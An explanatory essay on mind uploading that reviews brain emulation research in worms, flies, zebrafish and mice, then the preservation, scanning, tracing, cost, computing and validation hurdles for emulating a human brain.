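In 2024 Naval asked Deutsch what would happen if someone copied a mind a billion times. Deutsch thinks people exaggerate both the promise and the problem, because computing isn't free. He was discussing AGIs, but the same applies to uploads. If a copy runs on the original's computer, each gets half the memory and half the processing time. If a billion copies shared a machine that had enough memory for them all but could run only one mind at normal speed, each would take about 32 years to think for a second. To avoid sharing, someone would have to buy every copy its own computer. Deutsch adds that the computer should belong to the mind running on it, because a person who doesn't own their body is a slave.

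Copying would also complicate laws that assume each person is one body. If Dave's copy wakes up in a computer while Dave is still alive, both remember buying Dave's house and marrying his wife. Chalmers says it's natural to give the copy some rights but let the original Dave keep his possessions. That division is harder to justify if Parfit is right and Dave has survived equally well as both.

Deutsch says the rule of one person, one vote would have to change, because it is unclear whether a billion copies should get a vote each or share one. He doesn't expect this to be very difficult, because societies already protect the rights of people who can't vote, such as children and recent immigrants. But unlike adult immigrants, copies could be created by buying hardware. If every copy had a vote, a rich candidate in a town of 50,000 voters could win by paying for 50,001 computers to run copies.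 If all the copies shared one vote, they would soon disagree about how to use it, because each would have lived a different life after the copying.

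## Attempts to simulate the brains of worms, flies and mice

Nobody can yet copy a human brain into a computer, but researchers have tried to build working models of much smaller brains. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews these attempts. It uses "emulation" only for models that reproduce a brain's internal causes and effects, and "simulation" for models that match only its outputs.

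Emulating a brain requires three kinds of work. First, researchers record the activity of neurons in a living animal, preferably while switching some of them on or off to see what changes. After the animal dies, they slice its brain, image the slices and trace the connections between neurons. Then they write a program that copies these connections and uses the recordings to set how strongly and how quickly each neuron responds.

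The *State of Brain Emulation 2025* website sets a minimum standard for brain emulation, under which a model must include nearly all the neurons, use an accurate connectome, distinguish cell types, and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. The standard doesn't require learning, so a program could meet it and be unable to remember anything. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* uses a stricter standard, which no existing model meets. It adds the growth and pruning of connections, interacting chemical signals, and a virtual body.

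The data available in late 2025 varied a lot between species:

| Animal | Neurons | Share recorded at once, cell by cell | Wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | about 50% | complete, for about ten worms |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | 70–80% | scanned, with corrections under way |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 1% | complete, for one female and one male |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1–2% | one cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |

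Researchers have excellent wiring data for the fly but poor recordings of its brain activity, because its neurons are tiny and the air tubes in its brain scatter light. Recordings from the zebrafish larva are excellent because it is transparent, but its wiring data are poor.

### The worm

John White and colleagues published the wiring diagram of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm, in 1986. The work took about 15 years and included tracing neurons on printed micrographs with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. Sceptics often ask why, decades later, nobody has yet simulated the worm convincingly.

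One reason is that the diagram, like any connectome, lacks much of the information a program needs. It doesn't even reliably show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. Researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few worm neurons, because this requires dissecting the animal. The worm also has more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can drift to cells that have no synapse with the sender. The 1986 diagram also combined parts of five worms, and later maps showed that as many as 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age.

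The tools for filling these gaps came late. Researchers first used light to switch on worm neurons in 2005, and they could not follow individual neurons in a moving animal until later.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues directly tested how well the wiring predicts the flow of signals. They engineered worms whose neurons fire in response to purple light and glow when active. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, and watched the rest. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all the pairs in the head. About 6% of those pairs passed a strict test for a reliable response, and many pairs joined by a direct synapse showed no response.

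For comparison, Randi and colleagues built a model from the wiring and calculated how strongly each neuron should respond. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the sizes matched so poorly that R² was below zero, meaning that guessing the average measured response for every pair would have been more accurate. They then fitted the strength and sign of every existing connection to the measurements. The match improved but was still poor.

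Some signals bypassed the wiring diagram, so its missing numbers weren't the only problem. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better. Some neuropeptide signals took effect in under a second, as fast as researchers would expect from a synapse. Neuropeptides can also reverse the apparent effect of a connection. The neuron AFD has the chemical machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but it excites AIY because of the peptides it releases.

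These worms were immobile and less active than normal ones, so the measurements may not apply fully to a crawling worm. The measurements still provide the best available explanation of why the 1986 diagram wasn't enough.

Other researchers have given simulated worms bodies. The volunteer project OpenWorm began in 2011 and produced a worm that can wriggle forward, but at first its body sent no information back to its neurons. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, includes this feedback. It models 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 kinds of ion channel, and these neurons drive a body with 96 muscles. The worm's sensory input changes as it moves, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does.

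Zhao and colleagues checked the models of five neurons against electrical recordings and inferred the rest from similar cells. They used an optimising program to set the properties of the synapses so that the network's activity would resemble real recordings. The zigzag is therefore a success for the whole model, including the fitted parts, and doesn't show that the wiring alone would produce it. Schons calls today's digital animals "the world's most disappointing zoo" and says even the worm can't really crawl.

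Another approach ignores the wiring and trains a neural network to predict the worm's brain activity from past recordings. Simeon and colleagues did this with data from 284 worms and could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. By their scaling trend, predicting nine times as far ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, and the result would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

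### The fly

The fruit fly has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm, yet its wiring has been a better guide to at least some simple behaviours. In 2024, the FlyWire project completed a map of the roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses in an adult female's brain. Software traced the neurons, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map into a program with 127,400 neurons. Each is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which is little more than a single voltage. Incoming pulses raise or lower the voltage, and it leaks back towards its resting level in between. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. When neuron *i* fires, the voltage of neuron *j* changes in proportion to

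sᵢ × nᵢⱼ × W

where nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from *i* to *j*, sᵢ is +1 if *i* is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory, and W is the effect of one synapse.

For example, suppose W is 0.1 millivolts, the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, and half of any voltage above rest leaks away between pulses. If one neuron has 40 excitatory synapses onto another, each pulse raises the second neuron's voltage by 4 millivolts. The first pulse takes the second neuron to 4 millivolts above rest. This leaks to 2, and the second pulse takes it to 6. That leaks to 3, and the third pulse takes it to 7, so the neuron fires.

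Shiu and colleagues took the synapse counts from the map, the signs from predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, and the other constants from earlier studies of flies. They adjusted only W, which is the same for every synapse. They set it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would make MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

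The model's neurons have no shape and fire only when something stimulates them. It also leaves out gap junctions and neuropeptides, and its synapses never change.

Even so, the model did well in tests on feeding. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 runs when the researchers shuffled them randomly. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its feeding tube. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond, and that eight of them can activate MN9. Five of the ten are also necessary for the behaviour, but the model clearly identified only three of these.

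In a broader test, Shiu and colleagues used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its feeding tube, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 wouldn't, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. It's more impressive that the model found 10 of the 14 types that trigger the response, with only one false alarm.

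Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model was 91% accurate across 164 predictions, including tests of how flies groom their antennae. Shiu co-wrote the report and owns shares in Eon Systems, a brain emulation company, but the detailed feeding results make a figure like this believable.

The model wrongly predicted that a type of neuron called Phantom wouldn't activate MN9. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, and in a real fly this probably releases the feeding circuit from inhibition. In the model, that second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. The model also missed the effect of a type called Usnea, and a follow-up experiment suggested that Usnea works through neuropeptides.

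These tests involved only a small part of the brain. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 of the 127,400 neurons, about 0.36%. Feeding and grooming also have short routes from sensation to movement, so they are probably among the easiest behaviours to predict from wiring.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, instead used training to estimate the missing numbers. They modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, which repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times. They fixed the wiring and adjusted the unknown properties of each cell type until the network could detect motion in clips from an animated film. Although they didn't train it on recordings of neurons, its cells developed known properties of real ones. Some responded to light getting brighter and others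 to light getting dimmer, and the cells called T4 and T5 preferred motion in particular directions. The model's cells matched real ones much less well when it had the wrong wiring or the wrong signs, which set whether a connection excites or inhibits.

Guessing what this part of the brain is for helped the researchers set a training goal, but nobody could write down a similar goal for a whole animal.

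### Flies with virtual bodies

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly walking and grooming. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the fly as a copy of 139,255 neurons from a real brain, connected to a simulated body, and says it can't form memories. Nexithon also reports 91% "behavior accuracy" for the fly. This probably doesn't measure how well the fly walks, because Shiu's predictions, which didn't involve a body, have the same figure.

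The neuron count matches that of the FlyWire map, which covers the fly's brain but not its nerve cord, which contains the neurons that move the legs. So something other than that fly's own wiring must have turned the brain's output into steps.

Realistic movement is weak evidence that a model's brain works like the animal's. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe, Hu and Tuthill (2026) connected the wiring of a worm to the body of a fly. They fed sensory signals from the fly's body into the worm's network and trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The result walked very much like a real fly. A worm has no legs, so the skill must have come from the training. The reviewers wanted more analysis but found the evidence for the main point solid.

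A second wave of virtual flies followed in September 2026, after the HHMI Janelia research campus and Google released the wiring diagram of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, described in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. Hobbyists soon used it to build virtual flies that played video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find had no full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained heavily on one song, made little use of what it saw, and couldn't play other songs.

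*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobby project that closes the loop between brain and body. It simulates all 166,700 neurons of the male fly with Shiu's settings, takes input from a webcam, and drives a small walking machine whose motion sensors feed back into the simulated fly's sense of balance. On a home graphics card, it runs about 1.5 times faster than a real fly's nervous system, so computing power is no longer an obstacle for models this simple. But the program reduces the activity of the leg neurons to two motor speeds, left and right, which mechanical linkages convert into steps.

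### Zebrafish and mice

Researchers have recorded most of a vertebrate's brain at once in zebrafish larvae. For the public dataset ZAPBench, Lueckmann and colleagues recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. They took about one image a second, so they missed individual electrical pulses, which can come dozens of times a second. Programs trained on the data predict the neurons' activity well for the next moment, but their predictions get worse further ahead. Researchers are also mapping the connections between neurons in the same fish, which would let them study its wiring and activity together.

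A smaller study suggests why this could be useful. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 brainstem neurons that help control the eyes in one larval fish. A very simple model built from that wiring correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish.

Nobody expects to record the activity of a whole mouse brain with light microscopy. It can distinguish single cells only in the outer millimetre or so, and the best recordings sample about a million of the mouse's 70 million neurons twice a second. To emulate a mouse brain, researchers would have to infer what most neurons do from their structure.

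The MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025, collected data for learning how to do that. It recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex over nearly 20 hours, then imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* reports that nearly 12,000 neurons have both activity and wiring data. But by January 2025, people had checked and corrected only about 1,700 of the long fibres that carry the neurons' output.

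Wang and colleagues used recordings from this kind of experiment to train a network that predicts how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to films the mouse hasn't seen before. The network is one of the most impressive models of a mammal's brain, but it counts as a simulation because it learned from the neurons' activity and not from their wiring.

Researchers who do try to reproduce the mechanism have had to guess most of the wiring. Billeh and colleagues (2020) modelled part of the mouse's visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons and 179,000 simple ones around them. Experiments in animals later confirmed some of the model's predictions about the circuit, but another team found that its electrical currents didn't match recordings and had to adjust the connections. The Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses of rat cortex. Its software placed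 synapses where the branches of neurons came close together, then removed enough of them to match the measured density. The resulting model is useful for research, but it represents the cortex of a typical rat rather than that of any particular one.

Large models also run slowly. A simple model with as many neurons as a human brain took about ten hours on 14,012 graphics processors to simulate five minutes of activity, 120 times slower than real time.

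### Different settings that fit the same data

Different values of a model's unknown parameters can produce the same recordings, which is called the identifiability problem. A model could therefore be wrong even if it has a perfect wiring diagram and matches the recordings.

A chain of three neurons illustrates this. Neuron A drives a hidden neuron H, which drives neuron B. H's activity is *a* times A's, and B's is *b* times H's, so B's activity is *ab* times A's. If A is at 10 and B is at 60, *ab* must be 6, but *a* could be 2 and *b* 3, or *a* could be 1 and *b* 6. Both versions have the same wiring and fit every recording of A and B. But if someone stimulated H directly to a level of 10, B would go to 30 in the first version and 60 in the second. Recording H once would show which version is right.

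Real circuits offer many more such trade-offs. In a four-neuron example from *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (2017), the time a neuron needs to recover after firing has nearly the same effect as input from hidden cells. The number of solutions also depends on how exact the match must be. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searched a model built from a connectome for the smallest set of neurons that could perform one task. The search found a single smallest circuit with an error tolerance of 0.05, but at least three different sets of 148 or 149 neurons were good enough with a tolerance of 0.10.

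In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how many neurons researchers would have to record to predict the activity of the rest. They trained a simulated "student" network to copy the activity of a simulated "teacher" with the same wiring but different unknown properties. Matching the wiring alone often still let the student behave very differently from the teacher. Adding recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could make the student match the unrecorded neurons too. This is possible because neurons in a connected network don't vary independently, so each recording carries information about many others. The number of recordings needed depends on the network and on which neurons researchers record.

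This is encouraging for emulating a mouse, but the student's equations had the same form as the teacher's, so some setting of its numbers was exactly right. Researchers don't have that advantage. Randi and colleagues had measurements from nearly every neuron in the worm's head, and fitting the strengths of the known connections still gave a poor match. Researchers can't find the right settings by making more recordings if their model leaves out an important kind of signal.

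Switching neurons on and off gives more information than watching them, but a fly has about 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons to test. Pospisil and colleagues point out that only about 0.01% of these pairs have a synapse between them. If neurons without a synapse between them don't affect each other directly, only about 2 million pairs need testing. The worm's peptides give reason to doubt that assumption, though nobody has measured how much peptide signalling matters in flies.

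### Wiring and memory

The fly and worm results seem to conflict because the studies tested different things. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether particular neurons take part in a behaviour, while Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons. Predictions from the worm's wiring were also better than chance at the cruder task of separating large responses from small ones. Wiring seems to predict well which neurons matter but poorly exactly what they will do, and an uploaded person would need both.

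None of these projects has turned an individual animal's memories into a program. Flies do learn; for example, males court less after females reject them. The FlyWire map came from one fly, and some of what she had learned may be visible in her synapses. But nobody tested what she remembered before preserving her brain. Shiu's model also gives every synapse the same strength, so it would miss any memory that depended on strengthening or weakening existing synapses.

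A convincing experiment would start with two groups of flies, one trained to avoid a smell and the other to approach it. Researchers would map their brains and build a model of each fly without knowing its training. If the models avoided or approached the smell as the original flies had, that would be the first evidence that a memory can be copied from a brain scan into a computer.

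## What it would take to preserve, scan and run a human brain

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, but researchers have worked out most of the steps they would try to copy a human brain. To upload a dying person, technicians would have to preserve the brain, cut it up and image it, trace its neurons, find the molecules that affect how those neurons behave, turn the results into a program, run it, and check that it remembers and behaves as the person did.

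### Preserving the brain

A brain starts to break down within minutes of the heart stopping. The method with the best evidence for preventing this is aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which works like this:

1. Technicians pump fluid through the brain's blood vessels to wash out the blood.
2. They pump in glutaraldehyde, a chemical that bonds neighbouring proteins together and so holds them in place. It also kills any cells that are still alive.
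3. They gradually add an antifreeze, such as ethylene glycol, until there is too much of it for ice to form.
4. They cool the brain to about −135°C. The fluid turns into a glass, and chemical changes all but stop.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (*What are memories made of?*, 2025) cite evidence that preserving a brain this way keeps its connectome intact, along with the shapes and positions of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. They also expect proteins, fats and DNA to stay in place. Neurons stop firing, and the differences in charge across cell membranes disappear. Patients cooled for surgery recover from a similar loss of activity, but their brains are still alive. Nobody could restart Ruth's preserved brain, so running it as a program would depend entirely on what could be read from it.

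Her team would have to work fast. Nectome, a US company that tried a version of the method on pigs, found that the washing and fixing must begin within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, before clots block the vessels, according to press coverage quoted in the blog post *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2026). This nearly rules out people who die unexpectedly, but Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* describes the protocol as compatible with physician-assisted death. Future Timeline (2026) reports that Nectome's method preserved neurons, synapses and membranes throughout the pig brain. The company already sells the procedure. The AI researcher Max Harms bought two places at an early price of $20,000 each, and admits in *Nectome* that his enthusiasm for cryonics probably biases him.

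If technicians can't pump chemicals through a brain's blood vessels, they can fix the brain and soak it in antifreeze instead. *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* reports that the antifreeze took about 10 months to spread evenly through a whole human brain, and that shorter soaking left what looked like ice damage.

Technicians could look for failures by examining small samples under an electron microscope, which would show holes left by ice and burst membranes in unfixed tissue. But they could easily miss a small damaged patch. If 1% of Ruth's brain were ruined, 100 random samples would all look fine 37% of the time. Cutting that to 5% would take about 300 samples.

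### Cutting and imaging

The gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres wide, and the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide. An ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart. To trace neurons reliably, researchers want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across.

Electron microscopes can do this, but only with extremely thin slices. Zimmer (2025) describes how the MICrONS team cut one cubic millimetre of mouse brain into 28,000 slices. The fastest machines scan with 91 beams at once and average up to 200 million voxels a second, including downtime. If each voxel is 10 nanometres wide, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ of them. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the volume of a human brain at about 1.2 million cubic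 millimetres, so Ruth's has about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels. One machine would need about 190,000 years to scan them all. Finishing in ten years would take about 19,000 machines running day and night, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000. Each machine costs between $0.5 million and $10 million.

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that an ordinary microscope can show finer detail. Technicians soak the tissue in chemicals that form a gel like the absorbent material in nappies, anchor the tissue's molecules to it, and add water. The gel swells evenly and carries the molecules apart. If it swells to 20 times its original size in each direction, two points 20 nanometres apart end up 400 nanometres apart, far enough for the microscope to distinguish them. At that expansion, Ruth's whole brain would become nearly ten cubic metres of gel, though technicians would expand it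 in small pieces.

The best demonstration so far is LICONN, a method that imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, compared with 6.3 for the best electron microscope. But LICONN used a standard light microscope, which costs far less, and faster light microscopes exist.

Electron microscopy has been tested for decades and gives sharper images than tissue expansion, but the images are grey and show very little about which molecules are present. Researchers can stain expanded tissue with coloured antibodies that stick to particular proteins. The main risk of expansion is that the gel swells unevenly and tears or stretches fine fibres, which researchers can detect by imaging the same tissue before and after expansion. With electron microscopy, the usual failure is a lost or damaged slice,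 which leaves a gap in the image of every neuron that passed through it.

### Tracing the neurons

Software follows each neuron from one image to the next, and it can mistakenly split one neuron in two or merge two into one. Even very rare mistakes matter, because an axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images if the images are 20 nanometres apart. If the software loses the axon once in every 100,000 images, it will follow the whole millimetre correctly 61% of the time. Some of Ruth's axons run from the top of her brain to her spinal cord. At the same error rate, the chance of following an axon correctly for ten centimetres would be about 10⁻²².

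So people have to check the tracing. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex removed during epilepsy surgery, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting the tracing of each neuron. When the dataset was first released, they had finished 104 of about 16,000 cells.

PATHFINDER, a Google system, automates much of this. It generates many ways to join the fragments, and a second neural network checks whether each result looks like a real neuron. Its developers reported that it let people proofread 84 times as much tissue in the same time.

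Barcoding is a different solution. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit developing this method, gives each neuron a barcode, a combination of proteins that antibodies reveal as colours. If software loses track of an axon, it can look for the same combination further along. With 25 proteins, each either present or absent, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations. Around 2,400 of Ruth's neurons would share each one, but most would be far apart. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that only about 10 million neurons in a human brain would connect to another with the same barcode.

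Neurons have to make these proteins while they're alive. Viruses deliver the genes for them, but one of the better viruses that can travel through the blood reaches only 5–20% of the brain's cells. Ruth would need gene therapy throughout her brain before she died, and nobody could add barcodes to a brain already in storage.

Some tracing errors are easy to see. A neuron with two cell bodies is probably a merge, a long axon with no cell body is a split, and a barcode that changes halfway along an axon means the software has jumped to another cell.

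### What a wiring map leaves out

Like the worm's wiring diagram, a perfectly traced map of Ruth's brain would lack much of what a program needs:

- **Synaptic strength.** Researchers can estimate this from a synapse's size. In one region of mouse cortex, bigger synapses were reliably stronger.
- **Ion channels.** These proteins let charge through the membrane, and their types and numbers affect when a neuron fires. Electron microscopy doesn't distinguish them.
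- **Neuromodulators.** A scan would need to show which cells release these signalling chemicals, such as neuropeptides, and which have the receptors.
- **Electrical junctions.** The gap at these direct connections is about 2 nanometres wide, too small for a 10-nanometre scan, though antibodies can mark some of them.
- **Glia.** The images show their shapes but not how they influence nearby neurons.
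- **Ongoing plasticity.** Ruth's synapses were changing until she died. A scan gives their state at one moment and doesn't reveal the rules by which they change.

Expansion microscopy could fill in part of this list. Researchers have labelled about 20 proteins in expanded tissue by repeatedly staining, imaging and washing it. The LICONN team trained a neural network to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the tissue's structure alone. If that works for other proteins, technicians could stain a small part of Ruth's brain and predict where the proteins are in the rest. They could check the predictions on stained pieces not used to train the network.

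### Setting the parameters

Researchers who model small animals can adjust a model until its activity matches recordings. But they could record from at most a few hundred of Ruth's neurons, and only by putting electrodes in her brain. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain will probably never be possible.

The program would therefore have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape and molecules, using rules learned from other brains. To learn these rules, researchers could use living tissue that surgeons have removed from patients. They would inject current into a neuron, record its response, and then expand and stain the same cell. With enough examples, they could learn to predict a neuron's response from its shape and molecules.

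Researchers could test the rules on new cells, but a small error in the same direction everywhere would be hard to notice. If the rules made every inhibitory synapse 5% too weak, each cell might look normal on its own while the whole brain drifted towards a seizure.

In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people. Such a program might behave like a human, but it wouldn't reproduce the behavior of a specific person such as Ruth.

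### The cost, starting from a mouse

The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that mapping all the connections in a mouse's brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. E11 Bio's summary adds about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing neurons automatically. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimates that the manual proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years.

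A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. If every cost grows in proportion to volume, and automation then makes proofreading 84 times cheaper, the totals look like this:

| Step | Mouse | Human, by volume | Human, with cheaper proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $0.2–0.3 billion | $0.5–0.7 trillion | $0.5–0.7 trillion |
| Aligning and tracing | $0.8 billion | $1.9 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
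| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $17–50 trillion | $0.2–0.6 trillion |
| Total | $8–22 billion | $19–53 trillion | $2.6–3.2 trillion |

The higher figure in the middle column is nearly half of the world's annual economic output. Automated proofreading cuts the total by a factor of 7 to 16. Most of the remaining cost is computing, which is also getting cheaper.

Scaling by volume probably overstates the amount of proofreading needed. Neurons are more spread out in the human brain than in the mouse brain, so the human brain has only about 1,200 times as many.

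More recent estimates are much lower. Schons thinks new methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, which would mean $240 billion for a human brain if cost scales with volume. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, suggest that mapping a mouse brain could soon cost closer to $30 million, or $72 billion for a human brain. Payne works at E11 Bio, which hopes to do the mapping. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. To map Ruth's brain for about $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to roughly one cent, from about $100 in recent projects on small animals.

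### Storing the images

The images of the cubic millimetre of human cortex took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes). At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.6 zettabytes (1.6 × 10²¹ bytes). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, assuming 10-nanometre voxels of two bytes each. The world's total digital storage in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes, so Ruth's images would fill at least a tenth of it.

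One compression method shrinks such images 128-fold while keeping them good enough for tracing, which would reduce 2.4 zettabytes to about 19 exabytes. The largest data centres can hold several exabytes. Each protein imaged in its own colour would add about as much again.

The finished map would be tiny by comparison. The human neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 164 trillion synapses. Giving each of the brain's 86 billion neurons its own number takes 37 bits per number, because 2³⁷ is about 137 billion. If the file lists each neuron's synapses together, and stores 37 bits for the target of each synapse and 8 for its strength, it takes up about 0.9 petabytes, less than the images of a single cubic millimetre. But nobody could safely delete the images until they knew which details the program needed.

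### Running the program

The size of the computer Ruth needs depends on how much detail the program includes. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2008) describes possible levels of detail, from networks of simple spiking neurons down to individual molecules. Its estimates for running a human brain range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. Zanichelli and colleagues still call the requirement "radically uncertain", because nobody knows which level is enough.

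They work out two examples. In the simpler one, each neuron is a single voltage that leaks and fires, like those in the fly model. In the other, it has five connected compartments, each with its own ion channels, and its synapses tire or strengthen briefly with use. Applying their figures per neuron for the mouse to 86 billion neurons gives:

| | Single voltage | Five compartments |
|---|---|---|
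| Operations a second, per neuron | 0.3 million | 4 million |
| Operations a second, whole brain | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Memory per neuron | 15 kilobytes | 30 kilobytes |
| Memory, whole brain | 1.3 petabytes | 2.6 petabytes |

El Capitan, a US supercomputer, does about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, so in theory it could run either version. The AI company xAI built its Colossus cluster with 100,000 chips, which together had 8 petabytes of memory and a theoretical speed of about 10²⁰ simpler operations a second. The largest AI clusters of 2026 are bigger.

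Schons gives a similar figure for memory but about 10¹⁹ operations a second, even for the simplest neurons. The difference probably comes from how the program handles synapses. Updating 200 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, with five operations per update, takes 10¹⁹ operations a second. Updating a synapse only when a pulse arrives takes far fewer, because most neurons fire just a few times a second.

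Moving the data is harder than doing the arithmetic. The 86-billion-neuron simulation that ran 120 times slower than real time spent much of its running time waiting for messages between processors. It was also very rough. The researchers guessed its wiring from an MRI scan of one of their team and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, perhaps a tenth of the real number. Processing speed has been growing about threefold every two years, while the speed of connections between chips has grown 1.4-fold. At those rates, processing speed grows 243-fold in ten years and connection speed about 5-fold.

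Neither version includes long-term changes to synapses, so Ruth could hold a short conversation but never form a lasting memory of it. Adding those changes would take more computer memory and processing power, and researchers would first need to know the rules that govern them. At the top of Sandberg and Bostrom's range, 10³⁰ operations a second, running Ruth would take about 600 billion computers like El Capitan.

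She would also need a body, real or simulated, because brains depend on constant input. Some researchers think the body would have to match her old one closely, since her skills fit her own limbs and her moods depend on her hormones. Others point out that people who lose limbs or have organ transplants keep their memories and character. I find the second view more convincing about identity, but losing every familiar bodily sensation at once might terrify her.

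### Checking that the program is like Ruth

Scanning destroys the brain, so nobody could compare the program with the living Ruth. They would have to collect the evidence beforehand.

A fluent conversation wouldn't prove much, because a chatbot trained on Ruth's letters might manage one too. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the chatbot and a real emulation to differ when someone asks about a childhood event that the letters don't mention. The chatbot would probably make something up, while the emulation would remember the event or say that it didn't.

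Ruth could therefore memorise four words picked at random from a list of 8,000, and leave the only written copy with a lawyer. The chance of guessing them is about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁵. If the program could state all four, the memory must have come from her brain, unless someone cheated. The test would still cover only one memory, which she had rehearsed on purpose.

A broader test would use her ordinary opinions and memories. Suppose Ruth answers 1,000 private questions, answers them again a month later, and agrees with herself 85% of the time. The program should agree with her about as often. If an imitation trained on her letters agreed with her 75% of the time, 1,000 questions would easily be enough to tell the two apart, because chance would usually move each score by only about one percentage point.

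The program could pass both tests and still have a serious defect. Benzodiazepines, a common type of sedative, can stop people forming new memories while leaving old ones intact. An emulation with the wrong rules for changing its synapses might have the same problem. It would get Ruth's four words right on the first day and forget the test by the second. Testers would have to follow it for months to see whether it learned normally and kept a stable personality.

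They would also want to know whether it worked like her brain inside. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested accepting any differences smaller than the brain's own variation when it repeats the same task. That comparison requires recordings, and Ruth's would cover almost none of her neurons, so researchers would have to make it in animals instead.

The first step would be to read a memory from a map without running a program. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, describes a planned $100,000 prize for the first true demonstration. It also runs a challenge with known answers, so that researchers can score their methods. In *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), five experts discussed the problem, which was still unsolved. None of these tests could show that the program was conscious or that Ruth had survived as it.

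### What neuroscientists think

In late 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists whether a preserved brain would still contain its memories. They received 312 responses, 230 of them complete. Of the respondents, 33 had published on how brains store memory, and the other 279 had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference.

For one question, the neuroscientists imagined that aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation had worked and that the brain would last indefinitely, then estimated the probability that it would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41%, but opinion was divided, with answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median doesn't represent a typical neuroscientist's view.

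A harder question was whether an emulation could, in theory, reproduce the original animal's long-term memory. The median answer was 40% if researchers had only the preserved brain and recordings from other members of its species, and 62% if they had also recorded from the animal's own brain cells while it was alive.

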